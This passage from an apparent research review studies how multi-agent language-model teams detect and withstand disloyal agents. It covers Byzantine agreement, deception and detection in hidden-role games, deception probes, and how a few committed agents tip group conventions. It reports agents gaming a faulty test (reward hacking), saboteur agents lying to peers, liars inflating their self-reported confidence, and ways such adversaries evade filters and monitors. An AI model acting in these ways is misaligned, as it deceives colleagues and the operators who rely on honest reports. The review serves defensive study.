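Most operators can't redesign their network from scratch, so Jin, Mossel and Ramnarayan (2018) studied arbitrary networks in *Being Corrupt Requires Being Clever, But Detecting Corruption Doesn't*. Every network has a critical number, the fewest liars who could prevent the operator from finding even one loyal agent. If there are at most half that many liars, a fast algorithm always finds a loyal agent, and the operator doesn't need to know the critical number to use it. To prevent the operator from finding a loyal agent, the liars must choose their positions well. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no fast method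 can do this in every network with close to the minimum number of liars. This difficulty gives the operator little protection in a team of five, where a computer could try every combination of positions in an instant.

Jin and colleagues found nearly optimal strategies for the liars, in which some liars accuse each other. Exposing a saboteur therefore doesn't prove that an agent is loyal.

### Agreeing without finding the liar

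Sometimes a group doesn't need to know who is lying, as long as its loyal members all act on the same decision. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes generals who surround a city and communicate by messenger. A commander sends an order to the lieutenants, and any of the generals, including the commander, may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, that order must be the one the commander sent. The *Byzantine fault*, named after this story, is a failure in which a component may behave in any way, including sending different false messages to different peers.

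With three generals, a single traitor can prevent the loyal ones from agreeing on a plan. Suppose the commander orders Lieutenant 1 to attack, but Lieutenant 2 says the commander's order was to retreat. Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders, and Lieutenant 1 can't tell which. Since the commander may be loyal, Lieutenant 1 has to obey and attack. By the same reasoning, a loyal Lieutenant 2 who was told to retreat has to retreat. If the commander is the traitor and sent both orders, one lieutenant attacks and the other retreats.

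No method works for a group of $3f$ generals with $f$ traitors either. If one did, three generals could each play the parts of $f$ members and use it to overcome a single traitor, which is impossible. Tolerating $f$ traitors therefore takes at least $3f+1$ generals.

Four generals, a commander and three lieutenants, can reach agreement even if one of them is a traitor. The lieutenants tell each other which order they received from the commander, and each follows the majority of the three versions. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant lies, the two loyal lieutenants each have two correct versions out of three. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and compare the same three orders, so they reach the same result.

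Loyal lieutenants can agree without all of them learning who lied. Suppose a disloyal commander tells Lieutenants 1 and 2 to attack and Lieutenant 3 to retreat. All three attack. Lieutenant 3 can work out that the commander is the traitor, because otherwise both of the other lieutenants would have to be lying. But Lieutenants 1 and 2 can't rule out that Lieutenant 3 made up the order to retreat, and nothing Lieutenant 3 says will convince them, since a traitor could say the same.

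Identifying every liar takes only $2t+1$ members, while agreement takes $3f+1$, because the diagnosis model makes the task easier in two ways. Its loyal members can see whether a colleague is faulty, and they all report to one trusted reader. The generals can only compare messages, and a traitor can tell each of them something different.

Digital signatures remove much of that advantage. If nobody can forge or alter a loyal general's signed message, the lieutenants can show each other the orders they received. Two conflicting orders with the commander's signature prove that the commander is a traitor, and three generals can then cope with one traitor. Pease, Shostak and Lamport showed in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980) that signatures reduce the number of generals needed from $3f+1$ to $2f+1$. The 1982 algorithm delivers signed orders consistently with any number of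 traitors, but a group that then decides by majority vote still needs a loyal majority.

Designers of blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies, use the same idea to catch cheats. In *ZLB, a Blockchain Tolerating Colluding Majorities* (2023), two conflicting messages signed by the same sender count as a "Proof-of-Fraud". *Beyond Optimal Fault Tolerance* (2025) describes protocols in which any breakdown of consistency produces proof of guilt against a guaranteed share of the members. Even with this proof, the loyal members don't automatically agree on which members it proves guilty.

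Signatures expose a liar only if it contradicts itself. A saboteur in code review can tell all of its colleagues that a flawed change is safe and sign every copy. Its messages are consistent, so the others can't detect the lie by comparing them.

### Byzantine agreement with language models

The theorems guarantee that a suitable algorithm exists, but an agent that decides what to say by reading a prompt may not follow one. Several groups of researchers have tested what such agents do.

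Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave teams of Qwen3 agents up to 50 rounds to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50. No agent had a reason to prefer one number over another, but in only 41.6% of 600 runs without traitors did every agent settle on a number that one of them had started with. Teams using Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of runs, compared with 15.8% for the smaller Qwen3-8B. Groups of four succeeded more often than groups of 16 (46.6% against 33.3%).

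Warning the agents about possible traitors lowered their success rate even when there were none. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 75.4% of runs without the warning and 59.1% with it. When there were real traitors, groups mostly failed by running out of time and rarely settled on a bad number. These traitors had to send everyone the same message, unlike the traitor in the three-generals problem, who prevents agreement by sending conflicting ones.

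In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) tested whether a classical algorithm could help. They gave a similar task to 15 loyal agents running Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model. In theory, a group with 15 loyal members can tolerate up to seven traitors. With two traitors, the agents agreed in only one of ten trials at the standard setting, and with four in three of ten. They then had a program discard the highest and lowest proposals before each agent saw them, removing as many from each end as there were traitors. With this program, the agents agreed in every trial, both with two traitors and with four.

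The filter doesn't identify the traitors or need an exact count of them. It still worked when set for six traitors while the true number was zero, two or four. However, the traitors in this experiment had orders to push towards the extremes, which is the behaviour the filter removes. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that a more sophisticated adversary could evade it. Code reviews and plans also can't be ranked like numbers, so it isn't obvious what a program should discard.

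*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports good performance with six faulty agents out of seven, which seems to beat the classical $3f+1$ bound by a wide margin. The results don't contradict the bound, because it covers the worst possible liars, and the faulty agents here appear to have been weaker models that made mistakes, such as GPT-3.5-turbo alongside GPT-4o-mini. The researchers also chose ten questions per task on which the stronger model did well and the weaker one badly. A weak agent may accept a correct answer when it sees one, whereas a determined liar won't.

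Zheng and colleagues propose a method in which agents give more weight to peers with higher confidence. In one version, the agents report that confidence themselves. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested the method with seven agents, one of them an adversary that always claimed complete confidence. On 30 commonsense questions, with every agent able to message every other, the agents' average accuracy fell from 69.0% to 14.3%. When each agent instead scored its peers' answers itself and ignored some of the lowest-scoring ones, average accuracy stayed at 69.5%.

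An agent's statements about itself are evidently poor evidence when one agent lies. Independent scoring helps only if the agents can judge the answers, and this experiment used questions with known correct answers. If agents instead share their scores with the group, a liar can report false ones. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) simulates this attack with dishonest evaluators that give their allies 100 points and loyal agents zero.

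A group may also fail to act on what its members have noticed. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) had four agents play a game in which each earns 10 points if all cooperate. An agent that cooperates when someone else doesn't earns nothing, and one that refuses to cooperate always earns 3. One agent promised to cooperate in every round and never did, so no one could earn the 10 points. The loyal agents' cooperation fell from 98% in the first round to 43% in the second, which means that many still cooperated after being betrayed and earned nothing when they could have earned 3 points.

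El Mir and colleagues conclude that agents detect the betrayal within one round but fail to adapt as a group. In their analysis of the agents' reasoning, models that stopped cooperating mentioned the betrayal in 88–92% of traces, compared with 16–21% for models that continued. Some of the models that continued may therefore have paid little attention to the betrayal, which would be a simpler explanation for part of the failure to adapt.

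### Mistaken judges and shared blind spots

All of the identification methods above assume that loyal agents judge their colleagues correctly, which language models often do, but not always. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) measured how often models could pick the most reliable of four peers from a record of past interactions. On easier questions, most models were right more than 90% of the time. On harder ones, the strongest models stayed above 85%, while small Qwen3 models scored 40–52.5%, compared with 25% for guessing.

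Pairwise elimination handles such mistakes badly. In the earlier example of five reviewers, A is paired with B, C is paired with D, and the saboteur E is left over. If A wrongly accuses B, the operator sets both aside. D can then get itself and C set aside by accusing C. That leaves only E, which the operator certifies as loyal. If each judgement has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, at least one of A and B will wrongly accuse the other in 19% of cases.

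Alon and colleagues left the effect of honest errors as an open question. They point out that such errors make it impossible to be certain about any individual, so the operator would have to aim for a classification that is mostly right with high probability. Jin and colleagues cite inaccurate auditors as one reason real corruption is so much harder to detect than their theorems suggest.

Collecting more opinions averages out errors only when the errors are independent. Agents that run on the same model tend to make the same errors, and different models often do too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two related Llama models gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong, and that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

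Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much information a panel of different models provides. If $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$ between their errors, they are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent judges. Nine models from seven families had to decide how pairs of sentences were logically related. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes the nine worth only 2.18 independent votes. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single model (71.8%) and far below the 94% or so that independent judges with the same error rates would have reached. Even unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time. Many of the items were ones on which human annotators also disagreed, so the figures could be better for clearer questions.

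Still, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern with legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

Shared errors can eliminate the honest majority among the five reviewers without any additional saboteurs. A loyal agent that misjudges its colleagues can do as much harm as a liar, so the outcome depends on how many reviewers are wrong at the same time. If five loyal reviewers each misjudge a suspect 10% of the time and their errors are independent, three or more will be wrong in less than 1% of cases. If they are copies that always make the same mistakes, all five will be wrong in 10% of cases.

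Copies of a model may also judge each other too favorably. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked eight medical answers without being told who wrote them. They placed answers from their own model family 1.27 positions higher on average than judges from other families did. If the same bias affects how agents judge their colleagues, loyal reviewers would be less likely to suspect a saboteur built on the same model as them.

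### When loyalty changes

The theorems also treat loyalty as a fixed property, but an agent's conduct can depend on a single sentence in its instructions. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test and forbade them to write code just to pass it. Of the agents working alone, 7% broke the rule, compared with 33% of those in teams in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. The researchers attributed the difference to one line in the teams' prompt, under which any code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. When they gave that line to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated.

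An agent that was loyal when its colleagues vouched for it may therefore behave differently after its next message or task. This makes it less reliable to cluster agents who vouch for each other, since their judgements may date from different times. Even if at most two of the five reviewers are disloyal at any moment, all five could have lied at some point over three rounds.

Computer scientists have studied a version of this problem in which an attacker can take over a different set of machines in every round. The meaning of agreement is then unclear. *Agreement Protocols on an Arbitrary Network* (2017) raises the question of whether it should cover all the machines that are loyal now, or only those that have always been loyal.

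The algorithm in *An Improved Approximate Consensus Algorithm in the Presence of Mobile Faults* (2017) brings the machines' values close together if there are at least $\lceil 7f/2\rceil+1$ machines, where $f$ is the largest number that can be faulty in one round. Tolerating ten faulty machines takes 36 in total, compared with 31 when the faulty set never changes. A machine must be able to detect that it has just recovered, so that it can stay silent for a round instead of passing on corrupted data. A language-model agent that drifted from its task and then returned to it might not detect the lapse, and the false statements it wrote in the meantime could still be in its context.

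## How well language models deceive and detect in hidden-role games

How well these methods work for AI agents depends on how well loyal agents recognise a liar and how well the liar deceives them. To measure both skills, researchers have language models play games with secret roles, such as Mafia. The researchers assign the roles, so unlike the operator of a working team, they know who the traitors are. The games encourage deception because it helps one side win. The software also logs every statement, vote and move, and often the players' private reasoning.

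These experiments led to the claim that deception improves faster than detection as models become more capable. If so, upgrading every agent in a group would make the group more vulnerable, because a hidden adversary would gain more from the upgrade than the loyal agents would. Some studies support the claim, but the largest study of models from 2026 suggests the opposite.

### Rating liars and detectors separately

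In the video game Among Us, most players are crewmates who do tasks around a spaceship, and a few are impostors who try to kill them without being seen. When someone reports a body or calls an emergency meeting, the survivors discuss what they saw and vote on whom to eject.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) had language models play a text version of *Among Us* with five crewmates and two impostors. The prompts contained the rules but no tips or examples of deception. The crewmates win by finishing their tasks or ejecting both impostors. The impostors win by outnumbering the crew or by lasting until step 50. The researchers ran 2,054 games with 18 models that were popular in April 2025.

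They gave each model two Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess. A model's games as an impostor determine its deception rating, and its games as a crewmate determine its detection rating. Both start at 1500. If an impostor has rating $R_i$ and the crewmates' average is $R_c$, the impostor's expected chance of winning is

$$E=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_c-R_i)/400}}.$$

After the game, the impostor's rating changes by $32(S-E)$, where $S$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and $E$ is the impostor's expected chance of winning. An impostor rated 1700 facing a crew that averages 1500 should win 76% of the time, so it gains about 8 points if it wins and loses about 24 if it doesn't.

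Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had much higher deception ratings than the other models, but smaller and non-reasoning models were about as good as they were at detection. In 400 further games between two models, Llama-3.3-70B did better as an impostor and the smaller Phi-4 did better as a crewmate. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso concluded that advances in frontier models improve deception more than detection.

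The ratings score the two roles separately but depend only on who won, so a team can win without deceiving or detecting anyone if the impostors hide until step 50 or the crew finishes its tasks. Team size may also distort the comparison. If a different model plays each of the two impostors and five crewmates, a single crewmate has less influence on the result than a single impostor. Detection ratings would then be closer together than deception ratings, even if the models differed as much in detection as in deception.

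### When one model plays every seat

*The Traitors* (Curvo, 2025) uses a game modelled on Mafia, with three traitors among ten players and a killing before the first vote. Curvo ran ten games with each of GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, using the same model for all ten players.

In the GPT-4o games, 93% of the traitors survived to the end, compared with 33% for each of the other models. Loyal GPT-4o players cast only 10% of their votes against traitors, compared with about 55% for the other models. Curvo suggested that deception may scale faster than detection, and others, including Rose and colleagues, have since cited this.

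But the two GPT-4o figures largely measure the same thing. When loyal players vote for the wrong people, the traitors survive, so the games can't show whether the traitors lied well or the voters judged badly. On the first day, a loyal player voting at random would pick a traitor 37.5% of the time, because three of the eight other survivors are traitors. The GPT-4o players did far worse, so something steered them towards loyal targets. It could have been the traitors' arguments or a habit of joining the first accusation. Curvo calls the results preliminary, and three models are too few to show how deception or detection scales.

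In *WOLF*, Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025) hypothesized that deception scales faster than detection, and tried to score individual statements. Their version of Werewolf has two werewolves, four villagers, a seer with the same power as Mafia's detective, and a doctor who can protect one player. After every statement, the speaker privately labels it as honest or deceptive, and the other players judge it. Over 100 games, the other players' judgments were right 52% of the time, and their suspicion scores had an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.58.

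These figures suggest very weak detection, but it is unclear what the judges were meant to detect. Villagers labelled 71% of their own statements as deceptive, and werewolves 76%, because the label also covers leaving something out. When the judges called a statement deceptive, they were right 72% of the time, which is hardly better than flagging statements at random, since 69% of all statements had the label. The abstract gives a total of 7,320 statements and a deception rate of 31% of turns for werewolves, but the results section gives a total of 324 statements. Agarwal and colleagues also don't name the model that played, so the experiment can't show how deception and detection change with model capability.

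The werewolves won 70 of the 100 games. This is weak evidence that they lie well, because in the similar game of Mafia, two mafiosi among seven players win 77% of games even when the citizens choose whom to vote for at random.

### A third skill: getting the truth across

Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, separated the skills by giving different models different roles. Their game, Mini-Mafia, has a mafioso, a detective and two villagers. During the only night, the mafioso kills one villager and the detective learns who the mafioso is. The three survivors then talk for two rounds and vote. The mafioso and the detective normally accuse each other, so the surviving villager decides the outcome.

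Ten models played 14,000 games, made up of 100 games for each of 140 combinations of models and roles. Costa and Vicente fitted the mafioso's chance of winning, $p$, with the formula

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=v\,(m-d),$$

where $m$ is the mafioso's ability to deceive, $d$ is the detective's ability to disclose what it knows, and $v$ is the villager's sensitivity to the difference. If $m-d$ is $-0.5$, the mafioso wins 38% of the time against a villager with $v=1$ and 27% against one with $v=2$.

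A more sensitive villager does worse, however, when the mafioso is the more convincing of the two. With $m-d=0.5$, raising $v$ from 1 to 2 increases the mafioso's chance from 62% to 73%. In the formula, the villager detects the mafioso by responding to the debate, so being more responsive helps only when the honest side argues better. On combinations left out of the fitting, the formula's squared error was 77% lower than that of always guessing one half, though it was least accurate where the mafioso had a large advantage.

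Larger models had no consistent advantage. As villagers, Grok 3 Mini voted correctly 85.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 only 50.6%, about the same as a coin toss. Models also varied widely in how much they disclosed as detectives. GPT-5 Mini revealed what it knew in the first round of 99.8% of its games, while Llama 3.1 8B kept its role hidden throughout 69.9% of its games. A group can evidently lose even when a loyal member knows who the traitor is. Detectives did 7.1 percentage points better when they spoke last.

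### Measuring belief instead of victory

An impostor can win without deceiving anyone, so a direct test of deception has to measure the other players' beliefs. *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026) did this in 8,718 games of Among Us with 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Before and after each meeting, every player estimated the probability that each of the others was an impostor.

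Let $b_j(i)$ be crewmate $j$'s estimate for impostor $i$. The impostor's deception score is the average fall in suspicion over the $N$ crewmates who gave estimates:

$$\Delta S_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_j\left(b_j^{\text{before}}(i)-b_j^{\text{after}}(i)\right).$$

All 21 models had negative average scores, between $-0.005$ and $-0.167$, when each played against copies of itself. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored $-0.112$, meaning that crewmates' suspicion of its impostors rose by about 11 percentage points per meeting. Mirakhor infers that the impostors won by killing and surviving rather than by persuading crewmates.

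That inference is a little too strong, because crewmates may become more suspicious of an impostor by pooling what they saw, even if the impostor says nothing. A good liar might slow this rise in suspicion without reversing it, and would still have a negative score.

In another 6,798 of the games, Mirakhor paired different models and compared win-based ratings with the belief scores. Crewmates' ratings correlated at 0.81 with their detection scores. Impostors' ratings correlated at only 0.22 with their deception scores, and at 0.47 with a score combining kills and survival. Two other rating systems did no better at measuring deception. Ratings like those of Golechha and Garriga-Alonso may therefore measure detection fairly well but deception hardly at all. Among the open-weight models, detection improved with size but deception did not, which is the reverse of the original claim.

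The software probably made deception harder, though. It helped the impostors by giving them ready-made alibis and rejecting their self-incriminating statements. But it also compared players' claims with the record of their movements and alerted listeners when it found a lie, a check that few working teams have.

The results for each group size are hard to reconcile with Mirakhor's description of detection as solved. The detection score is 1 minus the average squared error of a crewmate's estimates, so a perfect crewmate scores 1. A crewmate who knew only the number of impostors and suspected everyone equally would still score quite well. The last column gives this baseline at the start of the game. It is slightly lower once a crewmate has died.

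| Crewmates | Impostors | Crew's win rate | Average detection score | Score for suspecting everyone equally |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 1 | 93.5% | 0.871 | 0.813 |
| 5 | 1 | 92.3% | 0.883 | 0.840 |
| 4 | 2 | 45.6% | 0.749 | 0.760 |
| 5 | 2 | 65.2% | 0.776 | 0.778 |

The crewmates clearly did better than the baseline when there was one impostor, but with two they did no better on average than players who had learned nothing about who was guilty. Their estimates may have become so much less informative because two impostors can cover for each other.

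### Can win rates settle the dispute?

The table also shows why wins as an impostor can't be compared directly with wins as a crewmate. Adding one impostor to a crew of four halved the crew's win rate, with the same models playing. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) likewise found, in 1,100 games between copies of Llama 3.2, that each extra impostor sharply reduced the crew's chances. The roles are unequal when people play too. The mafia won twice as often as the bystanders in the games that *Putting the Con in Context* (2022) analysed.

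Win rates are more informative if the rules stay fixed while the model in every seat improves, because each role's built-in advantage then stays the same. A rising share of impostor wins would mean that the deceiving side was gaining more. In Mirakhor's games between copies of one model, the impostors' win rate fell from 60% with the small Llama-3.2-3B to 13% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.4 is an exception, as its impostors won 37% of their games, compared with 20% for the smaller GPT-5.4-Mini, though each of these models played only 60 games. Curvo's games also differ from the overall trend, since GPT-4o's traitors survived far more often than GPT-4o-mini's.

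In *Lies We Can See* (2026), Ahn, Kim and colleagues had models that process images play Among Us in a three-dimensional Minecraft world, with two impostors and six crewmates. Models that did well as impostors also tended to do well as crewmates, which suggests that general ability matters more than a special talent for either role.

The claim that deception outpaces detection thus rests mainly on win-based ratings of models from early 2025 and on Curvo's 30 games. Mirakhor has the best evidence against it, but its automatic lie detection limits how far that evidence applies elsewhere. The question remains open, so operators shouldn't assume that a newer model will be better or worse at catching its own copies.

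### Vague words and harmless-looking actions

Milkowski and Weninger also found that impostors rarely lied outright and mostly deceived through vague or hedged statements. Impostors became more deceptive under pressure, but this was not reliably linked to winning. The amount of talk made almost no difference to the crew's chances, but crews that turned their discussions into ejections won much more often.

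Vague language is a poor basis for a detector because honest players hedge too. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026), an analysis of Werewolf games that language models played in Chinese, notes that earlier research suggests which verbal cues to look at but doesn't validate them as measures of deception.

In the games run by Ahn and colleagues, actions mattered more than words. Winning models differed most clearly from losing ones in how well their impostors imitated the ordinary behaviour of crewmates, which a monitor that read only the meetings would have missed.

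The software around a model can matter as much as the model itself. Ahn and colleagues ran 192 matches with GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3.6-27B, varying the agents' memory, planning, reflection and prompts. These changes alone shifted the impostors' win rate. Impostors restricted to a first-person view made no kills in ten games, so a low score in a hidden-role game may reflect poor navigation rather than poor deception.

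### Comparisons with people

There is less evidence about how models compare with human players, and most of it concerns older models. *Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, 2026) simulated 35 Mafia games with GPT-4o and asked GPT-4-Turbo to identify the mafia from the transcripts. GPT-4-Turbo was less accurate on these transcripts than on those of human games. The GPT-4o mafia may have hidden better than people do, but the GPT-4o citizens may also have asked worse questions and left fewer clues.

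The review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a system combining GPT-4 with a trained method for choosing moves won as often as humans did in the werewolf role. *RogueAI* (2026) has one human question two models in free conversation to test whether a person can catch a deceptive model.

### Probes trained for the game

Hidden-role games also provide labelled examples for testing whether a model's activations reveal deception. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained probes on activations from the middle of Phi-4's 40 layers. The training text came from outside the game and contrasted honest with dishonest behaviour. In Among Us, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.94 for lying and 0.99 for deception, which also includes misleading but true statements.

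An impostor's prompt identifies it as an impostor. Deception in the game correlates strongly with this role, so a probe could score well by detecting only the role. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that their methods might work for this uninteresting reason.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) uses data that separate lying from being an impostor. Its 6,464 statements from the same game fall into four groups, according to whether the speaker is an impostor or a crewmate and whether the statement is false. A probe that detected only the role would flag an impostor's true statements and miss a crewmate's lies. Because crewmates rarely lie, the researchers produced all 1,616 of their false statements by telling models to assert a particular falsehood. A model's internal state may be different when it lies without being told to.

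Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also searched for individual components of the activations that track honesty. The best one had an AUROC of 0.967, but adjusting it didn't make impostors more honest. Small adjustments didn't change their behavior, and large ones made them hallucinate.

Outside games, *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on agents that used tools under pressure. Its probe for false statements had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of cases at a false-alarm rate of 2%, but only 18.9% at a rate of 1%.

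### From the game table to a working team

Players in these games know that there is a traitor. In a seven-player game with two impostors, 29% of the players are guilty from the start, and a dead body proves that a killer is present. The code-review team from the first section has no such warning. If one reviewer in a hundred is a saboteur, the level of suspicion that wins a game would mostly produce false accusations. The experiment with Qwen3 agents showed that warning a loyal team about traitors can also do damage.

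The impostor's role also requires deception. Curvo prompted the traitors to deceive, while Golechha and Garriga-Alonso gave the models only the rules and left them to work out that lying would help. Both experiments measure what a model can do when deception is part of the game, not how often a model with an ordinary job would choose to deceive its colleagues.

A working team produces something that others can inspect, unlike the players in most of these games. When a code reviewer says a change is safe, a colleague can read the code or run a test, which should make some lies easier to catch than in Mafia. The closest equivalent is the automatic checks in Mirakhor's games, which compared claims with recorded movements. But a missed bug, unlike a murder in Among Us, may be an honest mistake.

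Treating suspicious-looking players as guilty would be especially harmful in a real team. *Triadic Werewolf* (2026) points out that players can win ordinary Werewolf by asking only who looks suspicious, and adds a third faction that benefits from attracting suspicion. In the games run by Agarwal and colleagues, the loyal doctor was the most suspected player, with an average suspicion of 61%, compared with 53% for the werewolves. The doctor had private duties and a reason to be guarded about them. An agent that handles passwords or confidential reports for a company is in a similar position, and its colleagues might well vote to remove it first.

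## How far a few disloyal agents can move a group

A disloyal agent in a working group can do damage by changing the behavior of loyal agents who think they are just following their colleagues. Unlike a traitor in a hidden-role game, it may not need to avoid being voted out. Biologists and sociologists have long studied how many members it takes to sway a group this way, and researchers have recently measured it in groups of language models.

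### Steering a group that can't tell who is steering

In a school of fish or a swarm of bees, often only a few animals know the way. Couzin, Krause and colleagues (2005), in *Effective leadership and decision-making in animal groups on the move*, simulated such groups to see whether the others need to know who the guides are. Each simulated animal turns away from neighbours that come too close, and otherwise moves towards the animals nearby and lines up with them. These rules give it a direction $\hat d$. An informed animal also has a preferred direction $g$, and it moves along

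$$\hat d+\omega g,$$

where $\omega$ (omega) measures how strongly it insists. For an uninformed animal, $\omega$ is zero. No animal can tell which of the others are informed.

A few informed animals were enough to steer the whole group, and the share needed fell as the group grew. In real honeybee swarms, about 5% of the bees can guide the rest to a new nest. The uninformed animals have no preferred direction, so they don't oppose the small but consistent influence of the informed ones. In groups of 50 with five informed members, having those members give more weight to their preferred direction (a higher $\omega$) kept the group closer to that course but also made it more likely to break apart.

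In *Uninformed Individuals Promote Democratic Consensus in Animal Groups*, Couzin, Ioannou and colleagues (2011) added a conflict between six simulated animals that preferred one target and five that preferred another. The six usually prevailed when both sides were equally insistent, but the five prevailed once they became insistent enough. Adding animals with no preference let the six prevail again.

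This happens because stubborn members make their side look more popular than it is. Animals without a preference go wherever most of their neighbours seem to be going, so they amplify even a slight lead in numbers and dilute the effect of stubbornness. The benefit of adding such animals peaks and then fades, because a group made up almost entirely of followers responds mostly to noise.

The team tested the prediction on golden shiners, a schooling fish. They trained six fish to swim to a blue target and five to swim to a yellow one, a color the species already prefers. With no untrained fish present, the five determined where the group went. The group went to the blue target more often as five and then ten untrained fish were added. There were only 18 trials for each group size, but the trend was statistically significant. When the majority was trained to swim to the yellow target instead,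 the group went there in 72% of the trials, and adding untrained fish made no difference.

The uninformed members help the minority in the 2005 model and the majority in the 2011 one because they follow whichever side they see most of. They magnify the saboteurs' influence if only the saboteurs have a preference, but protect the group if most of the members with a preference are loyal. If AI agents behave like these fish, adding reviewers who know nothing about a code change would help only when loyal experts outnumber disloyal ones.

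### Overturning a convention

A group that has already settled on a convention is harder to move. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) measured how much harder, using 194 people recruited online in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired people at random, showed both partners the same face and asked each to name it. Partners earned money if they gave the same name and lost money otherwise. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then introduced confederates who always used another.

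In five of the groups, confederates made up less than 25% of the members, and on average only 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the other five groups, confederates made up 25–31%, and at least 72% of the others switched. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate determined whether most of the others switched.

The researchers' model explains why the threshold is so sharp. Each person uses whichever name recent partners have used most. If someone remembers 12 partners and 15% of the group are confederates, at least seven of those 12 will be confederates only about 0.07% of the time. At 25%, this happens about 1.4% of the time, or 20 times as often. Everyone who switches then shows the new name to others, which makes further switches more likely. Centola and colleagues stress that 25% is not universal. In their model, longer memories and attachment to the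 old convention both raise the threshold.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had language models play nearly the same game, called the *naming game*. A program picks two agents at random from a population, usually of 24. It gives each agent the rules, the allowed names in random order, and a record of the choices and points from that agent's last five encounters. Both agents then choose a name at the same time. They each gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't. The program updates their records and picks another pair.

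The prompt doesn't mention a wider population, and agents earn no points for group-wide agreement. Even so, with ten names to choose from, three of the four models settled on a single name by round 15.

When agents had only two names to choose from, different populations of the same model tended to settle on the same name, even when individual agents had no initial preference. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this name the strong convention and the other the weak one. They tested how stable each convention was by filling every agent's memory with one name and then introducing agents that always used the other.

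| Model | Population | Committed agents needed to overturn the strong convention | Committed agents needed to overturn the weak convention |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3-70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Llama-2-70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet came close to the human result. Populations of Llama-3.1-70B abandoned the weak convention without any committed agents, while Llama-2-70B needed so many that they were no longer a minority. The number of allies an adversary needs therefore depends on its goal, and one agent may be enough if the model is already biased toward that goal.

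The models in the table are old, and the rows aren't strictly comparable. The Llama-3-70B agents had a memory of three encounters instead of five, and their figures come from three runs instead of ten. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports that collective biases change with group size differently in different models, so a threshold measured with 24 agents may not hold for 1,000.

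In both experiments anyone could meet anyone, whereas most working agents communicate with only a few others. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, placed 10,000 simulated agents on networks. To keep the cost down, they replaced live models with tables of the choices that four models make in every possible state of memory. In the most uneven network, where a few agents had many more contacts than the rest, the median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was 16% when they were placed at random, 35% when they had the fewest contacts, and 3% when they had the most.

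For most of the models, networks were also easier to tip than populations in which any agent could meet any other. A test in which all the agents talk to one another may therefore make a system look safer than it is. An agent that exchanges messages with every other agent, such as one that assigns the work, deserves more scrutiny than the others, even though it has only one vote.

### When the adversaries leave

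Removing the disloyal agents doesn't necessarily undo what they did. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeatedly picked an agent, showed it the current opinions of all the others and asked which of two positions it supported. For almost all combinations of nine models and 100 pairs of positions, the chance of choosing the first position fitted the formula

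$$P(m)=\tfrac12\left[1+\tanh\big(\beta(m+h)\big)\right].$$

Here $m$ is the first position's lead in the group, from $-1$ (nobody supports it) to 1 (everyone does), $\beta$ is the strength of conformity, and $h$ is the model's own leaning.

Suppose, as an invented example, that $\beta=2$ and $h=0.1$, so each agent leans slightly towards the first position. An agent chooses that position 60% of the time when the group is evenly split, but only 4% of the time when 95% of the group supports the second position. The group can therefore remain almost unanimous for a position that every member likes slightly less than the alternative.

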